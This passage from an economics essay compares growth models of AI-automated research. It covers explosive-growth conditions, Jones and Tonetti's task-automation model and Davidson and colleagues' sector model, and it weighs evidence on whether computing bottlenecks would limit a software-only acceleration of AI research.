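This is the goods-based equation with q as an extra constant. Trammell and Korinek make the same substitution in their review of growth models (last revised September 2025). With λ = 1 and φ = −2, long-run growth rises from n/3 to n/2, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent a year. Growth does not explode, because φ + λ is −1, below the threshold of 1.

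The exponent stays at −2 because economists estimated it from the number of researchers, and researchers are still the input. If research had followed the lab-equipment specification all along, with the matching exponent of −3, long-run growth would remain at 0.33 percent. AI could make research cheaper in such an economy, but it could not add a new feedback loop between output and research, because the economy already buys its research with output. The rise from n/3 to n/2 therefore depends on human labor having limited research before AI.

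The rise would be larger if the average human researcher has become less able as the profession has expanded. A company can avoid that problem by running many copies of its best model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for the decline in ability and raises the ratio λ/(1−φ) from 1/3 to 3/5. With the higher ratio, automating research would lift long-run growth from 0.6n to 1.5n, a large increase but not explosive growth.

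Growth could be much faster in the decades after the switch than in the long run. A human brain performs an estimated 10^15 computations per second. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Trammell and Korinek report that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in another five years.

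Suppose the switch to AI multiplied research labor by 64 at a given level of output, and q then stayed constant. Ideas would at first grow by 21 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent. This rate would fall to 4.3 percent after ten years and 1.2 percent after 50, and the stock of ideas would end up eight times as large as if AI had replaced human researchers one for one. The money for such an expansion exists, since US spending on information processing equipment is still below 2 percent of GDP. The burst of research might also produce machines that can do all other work, in which case growth need not slow again.

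### What would make growth explode

Better AI software and cheaper chips both raise q, the number of AI researchers that a unit of output buys. If a 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas, A, raises output per person by 1 percent and q by κ percent, the exponent on A becomes φ + λ·(1+κ). With λ = 1 and φ = −2, growth explodes if κ is above 2.

Such a large κ is less surprising given that research on chips and software has had much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole. Across the economy, economists find that 1 percent more research labor eventually raises productivity by about 1/3 percent. For semiconductors, Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 implies a figure of about 5 percent. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek cite Eth and Davidson's finding that the computing needed for many AI capabilities has halved roughly every year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little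 more slowly, so the figure for software is above 1 percent.

A figure above 1 is enough for software to improve at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes 1 percent more efficient, the same chips can run 1 percent more researchers, who then make the software more than 1 percent more efficient. However, both estimates could be too high. They count anything a field borrowed from other industries as the work of its own researchers, and AI researchers also need computing for experiments.

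Growth can also explode without special progress in computing if machines take over enough of production. Let output be Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is capital's share of production costs and rises as machines take over tasks. With research fully automated, the condition for explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek is

λ/(1−φ) > 1 − α

At a ratio of 1/3, capital's share has to exceed two-thirds, about twice its traditional value, but at Ekerdt and Wu's ratio of 3/5, it only has to exceed 40 percent. The condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so no task can hold back the others.

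### When machines make everything

If machines do all the work in production, output is Y = A·K, where A is the output, including new machines, that one machine can make in a year. If the economy invests a share i of its output and capital does not depreciate, capital grows at the rate i·A, and output grows at that rate plus the growth rate of A.

Growth then depends on who does the research. If people still do the research, as in the labor-only specification with φ = −2, ideas continue to grow at 0.33 percent a year. Capital growth, i·A, rises in proportion to the stock of ideas, A, so output growth rises forever but remains finite at every date because A does.

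If research uses goods instead, the research input is R = s·A·K. With λ = 1,

dA/dt = δ·s·K·A^(1+φ)

Dividing this by dK/dt = i·A·K removes time from the problem:

dA/dK = (δ·s/i)·A^φ

For any φ below 1, the solution is that A^(1−φ) rises in a straight line with K. Once the capital stock is large, A is therefore proportional to K^(1/(1−φ)), and the growth of capital becomes

dK/dt = constant · K^(1 + 1/(1−φ))

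The exponent is always above 1, so capital, ideas and output all become infinite at a finite date. With φ = −2 the exponent is 4/3, and with φ = −9 it is still 1.1. If φ is 1 or more, the explosion comes sooner. If ideas are harder to find, the explosion can come later, but it still happens, because even slow progress in A speeds up the accumulation of the capital that research uses.

The table compares the two cases with φ = −2. In both, capital initially grows by 5 percent a year and ideas by 0.33 percent.

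| Years after full automation of production | Output growth if people do the research | Output growth if research uses goods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 percent | 5.3 percent |
| 25 | 5.8 percent | 6.7 percent |
| 50 | 6.2 percent | 11 percent |
| 75 | 6.8 percent | 35 percent |
| 87 | 7.0 percent | infinite |

Aghion, Jones and Jones named these two outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any moment, while in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy with Y = A·K and steady technological progress, which corresponds to the middle column of the table.

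Their example of Type II differs from the right-hand column because people still make the goods. Capital does all the research, so dA/dt = K·A^φ while output is A·L, and growth explodes only if φ is above 0. This is the familiar condition φ + λ > 1 with λ = 1. Automating research alone would not cause an explosion at φ = −2, but automating the factories as well would cause one at any φ. For a forecaster who accepts the US estimate, automating production therefore matters more than automating research.

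People may save less as interest rates rise, but Trammell and Korinek show that, with standard preferences, saving does not fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating in the A·K economy. Land has a larger effect. If it accounts for a fixed 5 percent of production costs, growth with human researchers settles at 20 times the growth rate of ideas, or 6.7 percent, instead of accelerating forever. With goods-based research and φ = −2, growth still explodes, as it does whenever land's share is below one-third. The explosion would eventually stop only if production needed a resource that other inputs could not easily replace, so that its share of costs kept rising.

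### Partial automation

Full automation is an extreme assumption, and Aghion and colleagues also ask how much automation is enough. If tasks combine with an elasticity of 1, and machines do a share α of the tasks in production and a share β of those in research, a Type II explosion requires

β / [(1−α)·(1−φ)] > 1

when output is proportional to A. With φ = −2 and equal shares, machines have to do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both sectors. The published proof contained an error in its last step, which Jones acknowledges in notes on a copy of the chapter. Phil Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, so the condition stands. The notes also link to another proof by ChatGPT.

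If tasks are complements, no fixed share below 100 percent is enough. A one-time increase in automation then raises the level of ideas and leaves long-run growth unchanged, because the tasks that people still perform hold research back. Continuing automation can do more. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research labor per person grows at some rate c. Long-run growth is then

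g = (c + n)/(1−φ)

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 0.25 percent of the remaining research tasks each year. In the chapter's equations, c is then 0.5 percent. If φ = −2 and the population grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 0.5 percent a year.

Faster automation would not raise growth in this example. The formula holds only while capital grows faster than effective research labor, and at φ = −2 that ends when c reaches n/2. Beyond that point, research is short of capital rather than labor, and capital grows only as fast as output. Growth therefore stays at n/2, the same rate as in an economy where AI does all the research. As long as people make the goods and machines get no cheaper relative to those goods, automating research can raise long-run growth to at most 0.5 percent.

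Aghion and colleagues point out that bottlenecks can remain even when machines perform every task, because some essential inputs may improve slowly. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the efficiency of power plants.

### One automation process for factories and laboratories

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify these bottlenecks. It uses a lab-equipment model in which research receives a constant share of final output, with λ = 1 and φ = −2. Producing output requires many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is only 0.3. Within each task, however, machines can fully replace workers, and firms use whichever is cheaper. New ideas improve machines much more than workers, so machines gradually take over more tasks. This automation raises output and therefore the research budget, which leads to more ideas.

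Research uses final output, so automating a task for factories also automates it for laboratories. In this model, AI cannot excel at chemistry research while people still do most other work. This simplification is convenient, but it rules out the starting point of many AI forecasts, in which research is among the first activities AI takes over.

Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model to US history. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines performed in each period, and estimated from its answers that machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combining these shares with data on output and costs, they infer that the productivity of machines at a given task in private business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. In the computer sector, the difference is 9.5 points. They call the use of ChatGPT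 a "heroic measurement," and the results depend heavily on it. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The simulation results differ considerably between versions. The January 2026 version, which used an elasticity of 0.5 and a machine advantage of 5 points a year, produced the gains of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. In the March version, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of private business, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates at the pace of the computer sector.

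A further version had apparently appeared by July. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a scenario called "Moore's Law Everywhere," in which growth rises to 13 percent by 2040. The blogger thinks this is too slow and expects at least 30 percent by then, because automation could come earlier than the model allows. The March paper still included a warning that its numbers might change, so the exact dates deserve less weight than the mechanism behind them.

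That mechanism is easiest to see in a formula from the January version. It applies when the share of tasks that people perform shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it:

Φ = [λ/(1−φ)] · [θ_L + θ_K·s_K/(1−s_K)]

The first bracket is the familiar 1/3. The second is the percentage increase in output per person that eventually results from 1 percent more ideas. It depends on how much ideas improve workers (θ_L) and machines (θ_K), and on capital's share of income, s_K. If Φ is below 1, income per person grows at Φn/(1−Φ) in the long run. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes after roughly 1/((Φ−1)·g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate.

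In January, Φ was 1.4, which gives 178 years at an initial growth rate of 1.4 percent. The table applies the same formula to the March parameters. Its last column shows the case where only human researchers produce ideas. Income would then grow at Φn, because extra output would no longer pay for more research.

| Calibration | Φ | Time to infinite income, research uses output | Long-run growth, research uses human labor |
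|---|---|---|---|
| January version | 1.4 | 178 years | 1.4 percent |
| March, private business | 1.1 | about 530 years | 1.1 percent |
| March, computer sector | 2.5 | about 48 years | 2.5 percent |

The formula's 48 years run from 2020, which gives 2068, close to the simulated date of around 2060. The formula is much less informative for private business, because Φ is so near the threshold. It implies a long-run capital share of about 41 percent, but with the simulation's 36 percent, Φ would be 0.94 and growth would not explode.

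The choice of research input matters far more in this model than in an economy where people make the goods. Depending on that choice, the computer calibration produces either infinite income within a lifetime or steady growth of 2.5 percent. The choice matters more because, with automation, a 1 percent increase in ideas raises output by several percent. The extra output then increases the research budget, which multiplies the effect.

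In the January simulations, a future in which people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks looked almost identical to full automation for 75 years. Growth in that future eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume workers improve.

One calculation shows how strong the assumed bottlenecks are. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, which they take to be one-third of GDP, and that nothing else changes. Output rises by only 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its original level if it is 0.75. The calculation leaves out any new ideas the AI might produce.

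The January version contains one experiment in which productivity rises more in research than in the rest of the economy. A one-time rise of 25 percent in research productivity makes output 22 percent higher than the initial trend after 20 years, compared with 4 percent without the rise. Even a modest advantage for AI in research would therefore raise the 20-year output forecast substantially.

### Chips and software as separate research sectors

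Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give each kind of research its own returns. In their model, separate research sectors improve AI software, chips and technology in general, and AI can perform a share of workers' tasks in each sector and in goods production. AI labor accumulates through investment. More output pays for more computing, while better chips and software let each unit of spending support more AI workers.

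The best-known result is that AI has to take over only 13 percent of tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Long-run growth doubles at 8 percent.

A simplified calculation with the returns given earlier shows why the threshold is so low. If AI performs a share f of the tasks in every sector and the elasticity is 1, a 1 percent rise in the number of effective AI workers raises labor input by f percent in every sector. The table shows how much this increase eventually adds, through each sector, to the number of effective AI workers.

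| Where the additional AI labor works | Increase in effective AI workers |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5f percent |
| Software research | about f percent |
| Other research | 0.5f percent |
| Production of goods | f percent |
| Total | 7.5f percent |

The entry for other research is a productivity gain of f/3 percent, multiplied by 1.5 because higher output also leads to more ordinary capital. The loop sustains itself if 7.5f is at least 1, so f must be at least about 13 percent. This matches the published threshold, though the full model is more detailed.

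Chip research supplies two-thirds of the total. In this calculation, automating a task there is worth five times as much as automating one in the production of goods. In the column, Davidson and colleagues put the factor at about ten. The threshold is therefore sensitive to the returns in chip research. If much of the past progress in chips came from other industries, so that 1 percent more chip research improved chips by only 1 percent, the total would fall to 3.5f and the threshold would rise to 29 percent.

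Software research has a special role because AI might automate it completely, in which case it alone would contribute about 1 to the total and reach the threshold. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. The column describes this as an illustrative calculation without bottlenecks, and adds that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to explode.

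These results change when tasks are complements. If AI performs 13 percent of the tasks in each sector, the tasks initially have equal costs, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even an infinite number of AI workers could raise a sector's labor input by only 15 percent. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the limit is 6 percent. Each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, so the loop weakens as AI labor accumulates. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening."

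They accept that such bottlenecks are important but reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks, which gives the growing number of AI workers something useful to do. If this happens fast enough, growth can still explode. The 13 percent threshold then no longer applies, because an economy with complementary tasks needs automation to be rapid rather than to reach a particular share.

### Where the forecasts diverge

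The two models' forecasts differ mainly because of how tasks combine and where AI arrives first. The choice between labor-only and lab-equipment specifications explains little of the gap, since output funds research in both models.

| Assumption | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | 1 in the main results |
| Kinds of research | One, with φ = −2 | Several, with much better returns for chips and software |
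| Automation of research | At the same pace as production | Can be faster than in production |
| Pace of automation | Follows from new ideas and costs | Assumed, then varied |

The models give more similar results when one of them uses an assumption from the other. Jones and Tonetti get infinite income around 2060 if the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, even with an elasticity of 0.3. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that AI-driven growth could trail off if tasks were complements and automation slowed. Jones therefore expects growth to accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

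Evidence on the elasticity would help settle the dispute, but an economist would also need to know whether AI can take over the remaining tasks in chip design and manufacturing as quickly as it took over programming. If a chip laboratory still needs people for a tenth of its work, that tenth is a minor obstacle in a model with an elasticity of 1, but with an elasticity of 0.3 it limits the gain in the laboratory's labor input to a factor of 2.7, however many AI engineers the laboratory employs.

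Both models also assume that any number of researchers can work in parallel, so limits on dividing up research could make both too optimistic. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a technological explosion likely after research is automated, even with such limits.

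## AI research as a test case

In AI research, the main laboratory equipment is computing power. Researchers test a new training method by training models with and without it, and their supply of chips limits how many tests they can run and how large the models can be. AI companies have added researchers and chips very quickly and at different rates, so economists may learn more from the industry than from national statistics about how labor and equipment combine. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how the two combine. If research depends on labor alone, a company that automates its researchers' work could speed up progress many times over with the chips it already has.

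### Computing as labor and as equipment

The chips an AI company uses to run experiments are research goods. The chips it uses to run AI researchers, which write code, choose experiments and interpret results, supply research labor. A third group trains the models it releases. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) treats the three as separate inputs, because a shortage of one can hold back progress even when the others are plentiful.

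Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models AI labor as the amount of computing multiplied by software efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. A model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models, and the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. But leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so automation could multiply their research labor more than a thousandfold without adding any equipment for experiments.

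A company can also move chips between running AI researchers and running experiments, whereas a chemistry laboratory cannot convert staff into equipment. If experiments became the bottleneck, the company would shift chips to them. A company that had divided its research chips equally between the two uses could at most double its experiments this way.

Little is public about how companies divide their computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. They found no data on the share used to run AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not disclose the share itself.

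### Computer vision from 2012 to 2021

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson made an early attempt to measure both inputs. They studied 136 computer vision models that classified photographs or located objects in them. They measured each model's progress over a typical earlier model as the proportional gain in accuracy plus the proportional fall in errors, both in logarithms. By this measure, raising accuracy from 80 to 84 percent counts as progress of 27 percent.

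They estimated the computing used for each model from its published paper. Measuring the researchers' ability was harder because citation counts undervalue young scientists, so they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict citations and journal quality from the authors' records. They made the network compress those records into a single number for each team, which they used as their measure of research labor.

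In the pooled data, 1 percent more computing was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more research labor was associated with about 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. A laboratory that minimized its costs would divide its budget in proportion to these elasticities. Across all versions of the estimate, computing would take 29 to 44 percent of the budget, compared with 3 to 20 percent for equipment in most US science and engineering. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, was close to 1.

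Besiroglu and colleagues then asked what would happen if deep learning made all research equally dependent on capital. If β is the exponent on research capital and γ the exponent on research labor, long-run growth in their model is

g = (β + γ)·n / (1 − β − φ)

A higher β raises growth because capital can grow faster than the population. They inferred from their pooled results that US productivity growth would rise to between 2.1 and 2.4 percent a year, about twice its average since 1948.

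The calculation uses a spillover exponent φ of 1/2, far above the −2 that fits aggregate US data. With φ = 1/2, γ = 0.4 and population growth of 1 percent, raising capital's share from 10 to 34 percent raises growth from 1.0 to 2.1 percent. With φ = −2, the same change raises growth only from 0.15 to 0.22 percent. Growth rises in both cases but by very different amounts, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

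The computing estimates probably also leave out many failed experiments, since they come from published papers. And if a larger model was more accurate only because of its size, the method counts the improvement as a new idea. The results therefore mix the benefit of training larger models with the benefit of running more experiments, and forecasting automated research requires separating the two.

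### Four companies and two elasticities

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu used companies' spending choices instead. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/r)

Here K is research computing, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of computing. As before, σ measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to relative prices. Over the period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and computing per employee rose even faster than its relative price fell. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labor and computing are strong substitutes.

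The second version measures equipment by the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, meaning one of the company's largest models. The reasoning is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the useful size of an experiment grows with the models. If T is the computing that the company uses to train its models, the number of experiments is

E = x·K/T

The factor x describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment with one-thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and experiments would be almost perfect complements.

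The same history can support both conclusions. Suppose a company's staff grows 10-fold, its research computing and the size of its training runs both grow 1,000-fold, and computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages. Computing per employee has risen 100-fold after a 10-fold change in relative prices, which implies a σ of 2. But each near-frontier experiment now needs 1,000 times as much computing, so it costs 100 times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per employee has fallen to a tenth, which implies a σ of 0.5.

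In both versions, computing takes a growing share of companies' budgets. If the relevant price is that of computing, which has fallen, this pattern is consistent with the inputs being substitutes. If it is the price of a frontier experiment, which has risen, the pattern is consistent with their being complements.

Whitfill and Wu call for caution and do not choose between the two versions. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites. The weakest series is research computing, which they set at one-third of training computing for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its computing for experiments that year implies a ratio 27 times as high. Such an error would affect the elasticity only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption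 also holds the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the decade, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong."

They note that if the first version were correct, adding training computing to the regression should not change σ, yet σ falls from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weaker than it looks, because their figure for research computing is just training computing divided by three. Training computing therefore appears on both sides of the equation and would explain most of the variation even if frontier experiments were irrelevant. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices, a value that would make the inputs mild complements.

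### The argument that chips would stop the acceleration

Some researchers expect a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. The objection that computing would stop it has five steps:

1. Better software requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments require computing.
2. In a software-only acceleration, AI labor multiplies while the stock of chips stays the same.
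3. Labor and experiments are complements.
4. The pace of progress therefore has a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are.
5. Ideas become harder to find, so progress at the ceiling gradually slows.

The first step is hard to dispute for current methods, and the second is true by definition. The fourth follows from the third if the constant-elasticity formula holds for very large amounts of labor, so most of the disagreement is about the third.

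Forethought's reply to this argument presents Epoch AI as one of the argument's main proponents. In the passage Forethought quotes, Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research and looks to other industries, citing Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. With σ at that level, Epoch AI expects the acceleration to end before efficiency has improved tenfold. If labor and computing have equal weights, the maximum pace is about five times the current one.

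Whitfill and Wu derive the exact conditions for explosive growth in software quality, A, when AI researchers run on a fixed number of chips. The number of AI researchers then rises in proportion to A, which adds a feedback loop like the one between output and research goods. The last column of the table uses λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, which Chan and colleagues take from estimates for three fields of AI research. The symbol a is labor's weight in research.

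| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | With the estimated exponents |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Met |
| σ = 1 | φ + a·λ > 1 | Met if a is above 72 percent |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | Not met |

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 may therefore not be enough for explosive growth. In computer vision, the results of Besiroglu and colleagues put labor's share between 56 and 71 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for only about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. The exponents are very uncertain, so this calculation doesn't rule out explosive growth at σ = 1. But a company could run short of computing even without the hard ceiling Epoch AI describes.

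### Forethought's replies

Forethought first objects to using an elasticity estimated from manufacturing. Economists estimate it from changes in the number of workers, but AI systems could also be smarter and faster than the researchers they replace. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone in their company were as good as its best employee. That exceeds the ceiling of five even without more researchers. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but laboratories probably have more to gain from brilliant workers than factories do.

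Another reply is to question the ceilings themselves. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply that unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up AI software progress by a factor of between 2 and 100. Forethought doubts ceilings below 10 and, less strongly, those below 30, because abundant labor could do so much to improve experiments and every part of the software. It therefore thinks that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The table shows the speed-up with fixed computing and equal weights.

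| Elasticity | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Labor × 100,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Within Forethought's preferred range, computing does little to slow the early stages of an acceleration but could stop it later. Forethought acknowledges that skeptics can accept a low ceiling on the speedup, and its own work offers some support for one. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed, while stressing their uncertainty, that abundant AI labor might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, a gain partly limited by the time experiments take. If those figures were ceilings, they would imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.81 with equal weights.

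The past decade provides a more concrete test of extreme extrapolation. Suppose a company's computing has grown a millionfold over ten years and its staff a hundredfold, and each input now accounts for half of research costs. With σ = 0.71, scarce computing would have accounted for 98 percent of costs at the start, and its share would have fallen since. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the share going to wages fell instead. A low elasticity of substitution between labor and raw computing is therefore hard to reconcile with the decade's record.

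A skeptic can avoid this problem by counting near-frontier experiments instead. If their number stayed constant while staff grew a hundredfold, the same elasticity implies that experiments' share of costs rose from 14 to 50 percent, which is at least the right direction. The historical record counts against Epoch AI's simplest argument but not against the version that counts near-frontier experiments.

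Forethought has two answers to that version. Researchers might be able to learn from ever smaller experiments, and algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. The second answer is less decisive for an individual company, because a company that always uses half its computing for tests at one-thousandth the size of its largest model can run as many of them as before, even if the industry as a whole runs fewer.

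The two sides also disagree about whether better software relieves the shortage. In a longer report, Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms have reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments over time. Chan and colleagues reply that the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient. If the useful size of an experiment depends on those runs, the number of experiments does not change. More efficient algorithms help if researchers want to reach a fixed level of capability, but not if every advance requires tests close to the new frontier.

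Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will achieve within one year what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

### Two forecasts for one industry

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adopts an extreme case of the lab-equipment view, in which experimental computing is the only research input. The paper forecasts the time horizon, a measure by the AI testing organization METR of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability. A one-month horizon means that the agents can do tasks that take a skilled person a month. At 50 percent reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

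In the model, the time horizon depends on training computing and the quality of algorithms. Algorithm quality follows the general idea production function, with experimental computing as the research input, so in the long run it grows at λ/(1−φ) times the growth rate of experimental computing. If experimental and training computing grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that shared rate, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the time horizon.

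Whitfill and colleagues apply this rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which computing grows more slowly from about 2028. They project that agents will reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implied. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

The choice of research input accounts for much of the delay. Suppose λ/(1−φ) is 1 and labor initially grows as fast as computing. If the growth rate of computing halves while that of labor stays the same, the growth rate of the time horizon falls by 50 percent when computing is the only research input, 38 percent when labor and computing have equal exponents, and 25 percent when labor is the only research input. In the last case, only the direct contribution of training computing slows, and there would be no overall slowdown if research labor grew 1.5 times as fast as computing originally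 did.

Whitfill and colleagues note that hiring might slow together with computing, in which case their original result still holds, and state that their model excludes a software-only acceleration by assumption. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon rises with training computing roughly as a power law. This supports the link between computing and capability, but it does not test the assumption about software-only acceleration, because the result would be the same if human insight produced all the algorithms.

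At the other extreme, Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if AI labor were the only research input. They assume that software quality now doubles every four and a half months. With full automation, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, so progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. In the computing-only model, software progress slows down if computing does not grow.

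More recent data fit the computing-only forecast poorly. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that on this trend agents will handle projects of several months by mid-2028. The computing-only model could match the drop in doubling time from seven months to three only if computing grew more than twice as fast as before. A steady relationship between computing and capability is therefore no longer a safe basis for the forecast. The faster pace does not prove that labor is the missing input, since new training methods may have changed how much capability a given amount of computing produces.

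### Experiments on computing budgets

New estimates in 2026 have not settled the value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call it mixed. Some new models leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, notes that experimental computing could be a strong complement to labor, but models only the computing that runs AI researchers.

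Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. With computing fixed, self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on the index to raise total research effort by at least 15 percent. They compare this threshold with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Capabilities had risen by 16 points since the first coding agents, so the reported gain was about 9 percent per point. They think the engineers overstated the gain, but that it is probably rising.

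In their formulas, much also depends on computing for AI researchers. If companies minimize costs, the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor they put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. The factor comes from older studies of different tasks, so it could easily be too low for current models.

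Cunningham and colleagues, like Whitfill and Wu, propose measuring σ directly through randomized trials of labor and experimental computing. Because these would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Like past data, twofold changes would reveal little about σ. But with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labor raises the research input twofold if σ is 0.5 and tenfold if σ is 1. Companies can increase a team's labor this much with AI agents, but not with people. Using AI labor would therefore make the experiment more informative as well as cheaper.

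A company could run many copies of the same research project and independently vary the number of agents and the amount of computing for their experiments. Choosing the project would be difficult, because METR (2026) warns that the problems in AI research benchmarks are often unlike work at the frontier, where earlier researchers have already found the easy improvements. Small projects would also not settle the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ, because they cannot show whether an idea works in the largest models. To test that, a company would have to take a random sample of ideas that worked in small experiments, try them at full scale, and record how many still worked.

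Spending data could provide evidence sooner. As AI researchers become cheaper to run, their share of research spending should rise if labor and experiments are substitutes, and fall if they are complements. The 100-fold increase at OpenAI looks like substitution, but AI agents had also just become able to do much more of the work, which alone would lead a company to buy more of them. The test will be more informative once AI performs most research tasks and the main change is in its price.

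### From chips to physical laboratories

Equipment is easier to replace or make go further in AI research than in other sciences, for several reasons. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model first, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate some results from very small scales. A clinical trial with one-thousandth of the patients would usually reveal nothing. Progress in AI also makes AI experiments cheaper, at least for a given level of capability, while a better theory of a disease does not make laboratory mice mature faster. Chips can also switch between running AI researchers and running experiments, but a biology laboratory cannot use the chips that run its AI scientists in place of microscopes.

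Chan and colleagues also distinguish AI research from biology by the feedback available to AI systems. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, all on the same computers. In biology, progress may depend more on measurements that are slow, noisy or expensive. Besiroglu and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results, which come from computer vision, a field where labeled data was unusually abundant. They expect researchers to create more data wherever it is valuable enough, partly through simulation and automated measurement, but creating it would require research goods.

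Computing also takes a much larger share of the budget in AI research than equipment does in most laboratory sciences. At the same elasticity, AI research would therefore have a lower ceiling.

Because of these differences, a high σ in AI research would be weak evidence about σ in chemistry or medicine. A low σ would be more informative. AI experiments are digital, fast and easy to shrink, so if researchers could not work around a shortage of them, researchers in fields whose experiments involve cells, patients or particle accelerators would probably have even more trouble.
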